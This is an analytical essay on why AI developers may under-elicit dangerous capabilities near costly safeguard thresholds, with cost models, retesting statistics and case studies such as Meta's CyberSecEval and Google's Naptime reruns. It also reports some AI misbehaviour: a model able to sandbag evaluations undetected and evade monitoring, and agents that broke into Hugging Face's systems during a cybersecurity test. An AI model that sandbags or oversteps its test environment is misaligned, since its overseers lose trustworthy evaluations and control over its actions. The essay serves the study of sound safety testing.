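# Developer incentives to under-elicit AI capabilities near costly safeguard thresholds

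## Capability thresholds, safeguards and elicitation

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Several have promised extra protections for any model whose abilities reach a stated level. The company usually runs the tests itself and pays for the protections, so it gains when a dangerous ability goes unmeasured. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. *Under-elicitation* is testing that shows less than the model could do for a realistic user or attacker, whether or not anyone intends that result.

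Developers make these promises in a *safety framework*, a published policy that links levels of dangerous ability to protective measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are two examples. A *capability threshold* is a level at which the framework calls for stronger protection. The protective measures, called *safeguards*, include filters against misuse, monitoring, delayed release, and security for the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

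The idea is slightly older than the frameworks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it is inclined to do so. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted testing before a large training run (on weaker models), at intervals during it, and again before release. Bad results would delay the training or restrict the release. The group also wanted outside researchers and auditors to take part, but saw no substitute for a developer's own tests, because its staff know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. That is a good reason, but it means that the company searching for dangerous capabilities is also the one that loses money if it finds them.

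Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the original proposal for such policies to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic at first committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, but by then lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on such policies.

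### One chain, from threat to safeguard

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 shows every link.

The first step is to identify a threat. OpenAI tracks abilities that could lead to "severe harm", by which it means killing or seriously injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, it worries that one person with a strong enough model could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

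OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each threat, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal.

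The company then runs automated tests, for which it has fixed in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold, and can follow them with slower work by human experts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. That made ExploitBench a *saturated test*, meaning that scores were too high for the test to measure further gains in ability. OpenAI was also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training. So it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of it. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It produced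 one attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

After the tests, OpenAI's staff compile the automated results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. The group makes a recommendation, senior leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. No score decides the outcome by itself, because OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If the automated scores stay below their cutoffs, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. Such a finding is called a *rule-out* when it justifies lighter safeguards.

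In early August, OpenAI announced that preliminary results for Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it began tightening its controls. This was *precautionary activation*, which means applying a threshold's safeguards because the company cannot rule out the capability, even though it has not shown that the model has it. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

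OpenAI's safeguards for Astra included training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In one set of tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The company also isolated its research computers more strictly and added automated monitoring that can halt the model mid-task. It limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

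### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI has been fairly open about the burden of its safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. At launch, OpenAI extended monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, again at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

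OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The threshold was not the only cause of these delays. The two-week pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay each one caused.

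Safeguards take up staff time and interrupt work. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate customers' work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious link to security.

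Anthropic's equivalent is a package called ASL-3, which its current policy applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 that include filters on user requests and model answers, a second, slower layer of monitoring, approval by several people before anyone accesses the weights, an in-house security team and physical sweeps for listening devices. Much of this is expensive to build and cheaper to reuse. OpenAI likewise expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those already in place for earlier ones. Most of the cost therefore comes with the first model to cross a threshold, so a company can save the most from a low score just before that point.

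### How testers elicit an ability

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can exploit a software flaw. The crudest method is to ask once, in plain words, and grade the reply. A better prompt gives clear instructions and asks the model to reason through the problem before answering ("chain-of-thought" prompting). With tools, the model can also run code and inspect the program instead of guessing how it works. The tester can go further with a *scaffold*, which is software around the model that supplies the tools, records what the model has tried, and feeds each result back for another step. The tester can also allow many attempts and keep the best.

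The last two methods change the model itself. In fine-tuning, the tester trains it further on similar tasks. Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, so a thorough tester also uses a version without refusals. Otherwise, a model that can build the exploit but declines to do so scores the same as one that cannot build it. Refusals would not stop an attacker with a good jailbreak or stolen weights.

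OpenAI aims for most of this list: the highest-capability settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds. It fits fine-tuning to the expected access, for instance when it plans to release the weights. Good elicitation takes skilled people and time, which are in short supply before a launch, so developers can fall short of such aims unintentionally. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting and picking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. In the same review it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid "rushed elicitation".

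Repeated attempts deserve some arithmetic, because they can change a result dramatically while the model stays the same. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Take a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task. It fails any one attempt with probability 0.9. If the attempts are independent, it fails ten in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so it succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. With twenty attempts the figure is 88%. In general, for a success rate p on each attempt:

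chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

How much a model's score rises with repeated attempts depends heavily on whether those attempts are independent. On a test of 100 tasks, one model could have a 10% chance of solving each task on every attempt, while another always solves the same ten tasks and no others. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but with ten attempts per task the first reaches about 65% and the second stays at 10%. A tester who has made only one attempt per task cannot tell the two models apart.

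The number of attempts an evaluation should allow depends on the attacker. A hacker can often see at once whether an exploit works and discard the failures. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to learn that they were wrong, and cannot easily try ten versions. A company that reports only pass@1 for hacking is therefore probably understating what a patient attacker would achieve.

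### Why a score is a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but failing may mean either that the model lacks it or that the tester hasn't found how to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that no principled method exists for telling these two apart, since more training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model might turn the failure into a success. For example, Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed how much chain-of-thought prompting could improve its performance. In its own framework, OpenAI likewise treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

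Contamination is the main exception. A model that has memorised the answers can score above its real ability, so OpenAI did not base its argument on Astra's perfect score.

Evaluations that rule out a dangerous capability can still be useful. Barnett and Thiergart concede that when the concern is human misuse, testers only need to find more of what a model can do than attackers will, rather than everything it could ever do. Testers start with advantages, such as fine-tuning and access to a version without refusals, but lose them if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart still thought it extremely likely that testing in 2024 missed important capabilities.

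The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the measured score and the score that thorough elicitation would reach. Companies can allow for it with a *safety buffer*, a margin between the score that triggers action and the score they think is dangerous. If a company believes 60% on some test is dangerous and sets its trigger at 40%, the buffer is 20 points. If weak testing then yields 35% where thorough testing would yield 62%, the elicitation gap is 27 points. The model is already past the score the company considers dangerous, but its measured score is too low to trigger action.

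A buffer works only if someone knows roughly how large the gap is between measured and actual capability, which is hard to estimate without thorough testing. The buffer must also cover capability growth between rounds of testing. Anthropic's early policy called for a margin wide enough for a sixfold scale-up, but in October 2024 the company acknowledged that its techniques could not confidently predict capabilities across such a scale-up.

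### Weak testing, sandbagging and withheld results

Readers often confuse three ways that a published score can understate a model's capabilities. The cases that follow concern the first, in which the developer tests weakly by skipping the scaffold, allowing only one attempt, or stopping when the results look reassuring.

In the second case, which researchers call *sandbagging*, the model itself underperforms. OpenAI defines it as a model's ability and propensity to respond to tests in a way that differs significantly from how it performs under real conditions. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform strategically without the monitors noticing. Any motive here is the model's, and sandbagging can mislead a developer that is trying hard to get a true score. The two problems can overlap, since a developer that tests lazily is less likely to catch a model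 that is holding back.

The third is withholding, where the company has the damaging result and does not publish it. Sometimes it has reasonable grounds, such as protecting safety or intellectual property. OpenAI reserves the right to redact findings for these reasons, and Anthropic does much the same in its risk reports but commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. A law that compels disclosure or an employee who speaks up can reveal a withheld result, but not a score that the company never obtained.

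## How a costly threshold rewards weaker testing

Suppose a company has a new AI model that thorough testing would place above a capability threshold. If the company tests thoroughly, it pays for the tests and then for the safeguards. If it tests weakly, the model scores below the threshold and the company saves on both, but it takes two risks. Someone may find out that the tests were weak, and the model may cause harm that the company has to pay for. On money alone, weak testing pays when

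K + c > qF + pL

where

- K is the cost of crossing the threshold, including the safeguards and any delay;
- c is the testing cost that the company saves;
- q is the chance that someone finds out;
- F is the penalty if they do, in fines, lost customers or lost reputation;
- pL is the expected harm that the company itself bears (p is the chance of a disaster and L is the company's share of the loss).

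In an invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, K = 60, c = 2, F = 200 and pL = 10. Thorough testing costs K + c, or 62. Weak testing costs qF + pL on average, or 200q + 10, so the company expects it to be cheaper if it thinks its chance of exposure, q, is below 52/200, or 0.26.

The price of the tests barely matters, since making them free would move the break-even point only from 0.26 to 0.25. Almost all of the incentive comes from K, so a company willing to spend 2 million on tests may still prefer not to know the answer. If K fell to 15 for a later model that reused existing safeguards, weak testing would pay only while q stayed below 0.035. With K back at 60, doubling the penalty to 400 would halve the break-even point to 0.13. That penalty would include any legal penalties for poor testing.

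L covers only the company's own loss. Suppose pL = 10 comes from a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the company 1,000 and society as a whole 20,000. If safeguards would prevent it, they are worth 200 to society, more than three times the 62 the company would have to spend. The company still gains from weak testing whenever q is below 0.26. In a real disaster, the gap between the company's loss and society's could be much wider, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

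In practice the company doesn't know beforehand whether its model is over the threshold. Call the chance that it is r. Thorough testing then costs c for certain but K only with probability r, and weak testing risks a penalty or a disaster only with probability r. Dividing through by r, weak testing pays when

K + c/r > qF + pL

With the same invented numbers, the break-even q is 0.27 when r is 0.5 and 0.45 when r is 0.05. It is often sensible to skip expensive tests on a model that is very unlikely to be dangerous. Limited testing is therefore poor evidence of a bad motive when the model is weak, but better evidence when everyone expects the model to be close to the threshold.

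The incentive can weaken testing even if no one at the company does this calculation, because the manager who sets the testing budget is also responsible for the launch date.

### An older result about product risks

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses a similar problem, in which firms can pay to learn how much harm their products will cause. Consumers know only how likely each level of harm is. If disclosure is voluntary, firms with bad news keep quiet and lose some sales, but not many, because consumers can't tell whether a silent firm ever investigated. If firms must disclose whatever they find, they can no longer hide bad news, so the information is worth less to them and fewer pay for it. Requiring disclosure without also requiring firms to investigate can even leave society worse off than requiring neither.

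Firms in this analysis still do some testing, because favorable results raise demand. The result holds if firms pay nothing for the harm their products cause, or pay only when they have been careless. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, consumers no longer need the information and the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

A capability threshold should discourage testing more than a disclosure duty does, because a bad result costs the company K on top of any lost sales. Consumer suspicion is also a weaker check on AI companies. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, consumers avoid a risky product because it may hurt them, but most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would not be the AI company's customers.

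Polinsky and Shavell conclude that if a government could perfectly regulate how hard firms look for risks, it should make them disclose everything they find. Real rules are far from perfect. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. A rule that a company must test its model for hacking ability leaves at least as much room for weak testing, unless it also covers the tools the model can use, the number of attempts it gets and the time allowed.

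### Three ways to a low score

The simplest way to get a low score is to put less effort into testing. A team's model might score 45% on a hacking test where 50% triggers safeguards. The team knows that a bug in its scaffold makes the model give up early, but fixing it would take two weeks and the launch is in ten days, so nobody does. The 45% is a real result, and no one has lied. If the model had scored 55%, the same team would probably have made time for the fix. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists giving up early, missing tools and wrongly formatted answers as faults that lower companies' scores and that real users can fix. Pressure can also come from above. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safety teams facing internal pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead.

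A company can also test well and then interpret the threshold leniently. Most thresholds are written in words, such as "significantly help", so someone has to decide which scores meet them. Suppose a model guides a novice through nine of the ten steps in making a pathogen. One person might decide that this isn't significant help because the novice still can't make the pathogen, while another might decide that it is because the novice now needs help with only one step. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous capability in Gemini 2.5 Pro because, as Stein-Perlman quotes it, the model did not "consistently or completely" get people through the key stages. By that standard, a model that usually gets people most of the way also stays below the threshold. The interpretation may be right, but the company did not say what result would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex later led to an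 open dispute about how to interpret a safety framework.

Finally, a developer can blame a high score on the test. The answers may have leaked into the training data, the grader may have been too generous, or the questions may have been too easy. These faults are common, and OpenAI was right to suspect one behind Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. But it becomes a problem when a developer checks only high scores for faults. Faults can also produce low scores, as the buggy scaffold did, but a company under deadline has much less reason to look for them.

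None of this requires dishonesty. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, within limits, by choosing the beliefs and methods of reasoning most likely to support them. Evaluation offers many opportunities for this, because almost every test has a defect that a careful person could object to in good faith.

### Rechecking only the alarms

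Rechecking an alarm is sensible. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warns that overly strict tests restrict useful models for no benefit and may lose their credibility before a real danger appears. But rechecking only alarms changes what the whole procedure can detect.

Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 70% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the test doesn't flag a model, the company accepts the result. If it does, the company runs the test again and acts only if the second run also flags the model. The company now acts on a dangerous model only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and false alarms fall to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

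Now suppose the company runs the test up to three times on every model, whatever the first result, and goes with the majority. It catches a dangerous model if all three runs flag it (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of about 78%. The same calculation gives a safe model about a 3% chance of being flagged. This rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single test.

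| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Average runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 70% | 10% | 1 |
| Repeat alarms only, both must agree | 49% | 1% | 1.2 |
| Majority of three, for every model | 78% | 3% | 2.2 |
| Repeat reassuring results only, either alarm counts | 91% | 19% | 1.8 |

The last column assumes that one model in five is dangerous and that the company stops testing once the outcome is settled. Majority voting needs almost twice as many runs as repeating only the alarms, so even a company with no interest in the outcome might be tempted to repeat only the alarms. The rule in the bottom row is just as one-sided in the opposite direction, and a company that feared missed dangers far more than false alarms might choose it.

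Experience can also make one-sided rechecking look better than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and the first test raises 22 alarms, 14 real and 8 false. On average, the second test dismisses about 11 of these, about 7 false and 4 real. Staff who reject an alarm after a retest are therefore right nearly two times in three. They could sincerely defend the practice on that record, even though about half of the dangerous models get through, 6 missed by the first test and about 4 dismissed by the second.

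All of these figures assume that errors are independent between runs, which is often not the case. If the model fails because the scaffold lacks a tool, it will fail again with the same scaffold, and a majority vote over three runs will count the same mistake three times. If errors are perfectly correlated, detection stays at 70% under either rule. To improve detection, the company has to vary the scaffold, the prompts or the testers between runs, for low scores as well as high ones.

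Drug makers face the same temptation when a batch fails a laboratory test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses it in its nonbinding guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). FDA inspectors had found firms that repeated a test until the batch passed and then ignored the failures, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance." It recommends instead that firms set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in light of the results. Firms should also report every result, and may discard one only after finding a specific fault in the test that explains it.

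The guidance still lets a firm overrule a bad result in some circumstances. In one example, a drug must contain 90 to 110% of its stated strength. The first test gives 89.5%, but seven retests all give about 99%. A firm that has investigated fully and found nothing wrong with the batch might reasonably release it. In another, the results of 89, 90 and 91% average a passing 90%, but the retests tend to confirm the original failure. The FDA also wants firms to worry about results that pass narrowly, and AI developers would benefit from doing the same.

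### Competition and late testing

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how well testing keeps up with AI progress. The model places all dangers on a single scale of severity and gives each level a test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect danger at that level. A system's estimated danger is the most severe level that any test detects. The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

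A company misses a crossing when every test between the threshold and the system's true level fails to detect anything. If the sensitivity is a constant k and the system is d units past the threshold, the chance of this is

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−kd)

For a system five units past the threshold, this is about 8% (e^(−2.5)) when k = 0.5 and almost zero when k = 2.

Bova and colleagues then model a case where sensitivity drops to 0.1 one unit past the threshold, perhaps because no one had the money to build harder tests. The weaker programme now misses the crossing with probability e^(−0.5×1 − 0.1×4), or about 41%. The stronger one, which starts with four times the sensitivity, misses it about 9% of the time. If sensitivity drops before the threshold, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. A large testing budget therefore gives little protection if most of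 it is spent on easy tests.

When sensitivity stays constant and danger rises by one unit per period, the stronger simulated programme detects the crossing half a period late on average, and the weaker one 1.5 periods late. These averages exclude cases in which the programme never detects the crossing.

To study competition, Bova and colleagues simulate a developer that starts with generous funding for new tests and cuts it as the rewards of a fast release grow. The early tests track the danger well until the systems outgrow them. The estimate then falls far behind just after the threshold, where the chance of detection becomes very small. After years of accurate estimates, outsiders might reasonably have come to trust them. A company that can guess its rivals' release dates is also under pressure to finish its own tests by then. Publishing results can add to this pressure. Shevlane and colleagues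 warned that a developer could learn from a competitor's dangerous-capability scores that it is falling behind, and give up some safety to catch up.

A company that starts testing late must build the same tests in less time, so it has to spend faster to reach the same detection rate. It also has fewer past measurements for estimating how fast the danger is growing, so it is less likely to aim its new tests at the right level. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers, because concentrating on either leaves a gap in coverage.

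The simulation is a weak guide to how companies behave. Bova and colleagues assume, following earlier theories of technology races, that competition reduces spending on testing. They show what would follow from that reduction without showing that it happens. They concede that several of their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they did not fit the model to real tests. They list motivated reasoning as a barrier to good testing, and suggest that staff under a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then design new tests to justify the dismissal. But their model has no false positives, so every dismissal in it is a mistake, and it can't be used to work out when rechecking an alarm is worthwhile.

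### What pushes the other way

Companies also want high scores because they sell their models' abilities. This should counter the incentive to test weakly most where the dangerous skill is close to a commercial one. A model that finds software flaws is valuable to programmers and security firms, so a company has good reason to find out how well it does this. Far fewer customers will pay for help with the hardest steps of growing a virus. Even when the skills are close, a company can run its coding benchmarks with full effort and its hacking tests with less care.

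Once a model is public, outsiders can retest it, which raises q. They cannot easily retest a model that the company uses only internally, and they usually work without fine-tuning or a version that never refuses. When outside evaluators do get better access, the company largely sets the terms, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges, but disagreements over publishing the findings soon followed.

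A retest that gets a higher score may not show that the company's own testing was weak. Without the principled check on elicitation that Barnett and Thiergart found lacking, the company can reply that the better method was unknown when it ran its test, and sometimes this will be true. In the inequality, q is the chance that someone shows the testing was weak by the standards of the time, which is lower than the chance that someone gets a higher score.

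Staff know which tests the company skipped, and they may object, leave or tell others. A missed danger can also hurt the company itself, for instance if the model breaks into company systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests that developers can improve their reputations by accepting credible outside scrutiny and showing how they respond to the weaknesses it finds.

These forces sometimes outweigh the incentive to test weakly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models in 2025 with extra precautions against weapons-related misuse. Anthropic, for instance, applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. A company that always chose the lowest-cost option in the inequality would not have done that unless it assigned a very high cost to missing a danger.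 It is much harder to know how often the incentive prevails, because outsiders can't distinguish a rule-out based on weak testing from a correct one.

### Telling the incentive from haste or inexperience

Weak testing can have innocent causes. A rushed company will cut corners on all its tests, including those it uses for marketing. An inexperienced company will overestimate some capabilities and underestimate others, and should make fewer mistakes as it learns. But if a company is responding to an incentive to avoid safeguards, the weakness of its tests should depend on where the threshold is.

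If developers want to avoid triggering costly safeguards, their testing effort should fall as models approach the threshold. Careful testers would put in more effort there, since a thorough test is worth more when the answer is in doubt. Investigators could compare the attempts, tools and working hours that a company gave to successive models. Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts on AI research tasks and later gave its models only one. That is consistent with the incentive to test less, but a single change could have many causes. It would be stronger evidence if the company had kept ten attempts for tasks that don't affect whether safeguards are required.

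Results might also cluster just below the threshold. The clearest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had an independent agency measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors had reported many readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher, and 29% of audits falsely put a reading below it. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them.

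The study also separates the effect of incentives from that of incompetence. The researchers randomly chose half of 473 plants for a new system in which plants no longer picked their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked a fifth of their readings. In the second year they also tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, which lack of skill can't explain. Duflo and colleagues could not tell which part of the new system had the largest effect, and they caution that the result may not carry over to other industries.

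There is far less data on AI. A company releases only a few major models a year, and many of its thresholds have no numerical limit for scores to cluster under. A more practical check, suggested by the Gujarat comparison, is whether the same testers work differently when nothing depends on the result. For example, a company might report a model's coding score using a polished scaffold and the best of many attempts, but its hacking score using a basic scaffold and one attempt. A deadline or a lack of skill would not easily explain the difference. There might be a good reason, such as that a real attacker would get only one try, but the company should be able to give it.

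Outsiders rarely have enough detail to make these comparisons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. None fully described how the testers had elicited the model's abilities. None specified what results would have overturned its conclusions, and unless a company sets that limit in advance, nobody can check whether it later moved the limit.

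An innocent choice of test can easily look like a motivated one, as an example from the o3 report shows. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from several, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. But SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out. Reed and colleagues also note that, in the same report, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice format of another biology test with open-ended questions and clearly explained the change. The state of testing at the time therefore explains OpenAI's choice of the easier virology format better than a wish for a low score does.

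## Company test scores that rose when the tests were run differently

In 2024 and 2025, several scores on dangerous-capability tests rose sharply when someone ran the test or counted the attempts differently. The best-known score went from 5% to 100%. These cases are the best public evidence of how large an elicitation gap can be, although some compare scores that don't measure quite the same thing.

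### Meta's hacking tests

In April 2024, Meta released *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests for language models. One test asks the model to carry out a buffer overflow attack. The model reads a short program that sets aside a fixed amount of memory for its input, then has to write an input long enough to spill into the neighbouring memory and change a number there. Changing the number scores 0.5, and changing it to a value in the right range scores 1. Meta ran its own Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models several times and averaged the scores. Most models scored zero. Based on all its exploitation tests, Meta concluded that language models at the time "aren't likely to disrupt" either hacking or the defence against it.

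Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran two groups of these tests. They thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. Meta had given the model a whole program and required a finished answer with no reasoning, whereas a human expert would try a guess and revise it based on the result. So Glazunov and Brand used a scaffold called Naptime, which let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check whether an attack had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

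They began by repeating Meta's method, to make sure that they could reproduce its results. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then got these scores on the buffer overflow test:

| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 5% in the usual summary is Meta's published score for GPT-4 Turbo, and the 100% is the same model's score with Naptime and ten attempts. Most of the rise came from the reasoning and the tools, which raised the model's single-attempt score from 0.02 to 0.71. Repeating Meta's prompt helped much less. After 20 attempts the model had changed the number but still not hit the right range, so Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at around 0.50.

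Their other result, a rise from 24% to 76% on tests that ask the model to crash a program, overstates how much Naptime helped. The 24% was the previous top score, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored only 16% in Meta's tests. Glazunov and Brand also added software that detects memory errors more consistently, which alone doubled the model's single-attempt score to 32%. Naptime raised that only to 36%, and the model needed 20 attempts to reach 76%. They then noticed that many of the programs had an easy way to crash that the test's designers hadn't intended. Once they removed it, the score with 20 attempts fell to 55%, compared with 32% for Meta's prompt under the same conditions. That 23-point gap is less than half the headline rise of 52 points. People who rerun a test can want a high score too, and Naptime was Google's own project, but Glazunov and Brand found the flaw themselves and published the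 lower score.

The size of the gap also varied widely between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, scored 0.19 on the buffer overflow test with Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, and only 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suspected their own prompt, which didn't tell the model that it had to exploit a vulnerability. When they added a sentence saying so, the score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, and they expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly. A company that measured the gap only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the first prompt, would have concluded that a safety buffer of a few points was enough, and the next model's gap would have been many times larger than that buffer.

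Even with these higher scores, GPT-4 Turbo was not a dangerous hacker. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would affect the daily work of security researchers. The tests always contain a flaw, and it is always clear where the model should send its input, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look. Stein-Perlman fairly concludes that Meta was right about the danger but wrong to think its tests had ruled it out.

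Meta's next round of tests is harder to excuse, because Google's results were already public and this time Meta's reassuring conclusion was about its own flagship model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (August 2024) reported that the new Llama 3 405B did better than the comparison models on a similar memory exploit but lacked "breakthrough exploitation capabilities". Meta listed the absence of step-by-step reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the method.

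### Anthropic's admission

Anthropic published no before-and-after scores when it admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Only verbal descriptions of the effect are available, and they differ. The company wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that standard techniques might have drawn out "slightly better model performance", and that the models were still "sufficiently far from the thresholds". A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had helped to write the new policy, said in an online discussion that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

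That is a reasonable defence if the distance to the thresholds was larger than the elicitation gap. But GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score rose 69 points when it was given tools and room to reason, so a distance of 40 points would have been too small on some tests. Anthropic could have settled this by rerunning a few of the weak tests with the missing techniques and publishing both scores.

Anthropic found these faults in a review of its own compliance and chose to publish them. A company trying to hide weak testing would be very unlikely to do that. But disclosure carried little risk at the time, because nobody thought the models were close to needing more safeguards.

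### Anthropic and METR on the same research tasks

RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks made by METR, such as making a piece of machine-learning code run faster. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the solution it started with, and 1 means it matched a human expert. In its early-2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said the model averaged 0.24 on a modified set of four of these tasks, a score the company called "well below human performance".

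The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.6 (a nickname for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet), had scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it. METR had already got 0.51 from it on the same four tasks, according to Stein-Perlman. Changing the tester therefore changed the score about ten times as much as changing the model did.

These two scores are much harder to compare than the ones from Naptime. Anthropic warned that its results were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, which it didn't describe but said it hoped to reduce later. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but acknowledged that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he hadn't investigated it.

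The way runs are combined into a score could alone produce a gap as large as the one between 0.21 and 0.51. In an invented example, a model scores 0.7 on 30% of its runs and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.21. If the tester instead keeps the best of four runs, the expected score is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7^4), or about 0.53, with no change to the prompt or tools. Without knowing how each organisation combined its runs, a reader can't say how much of the difference came from better elicitation.

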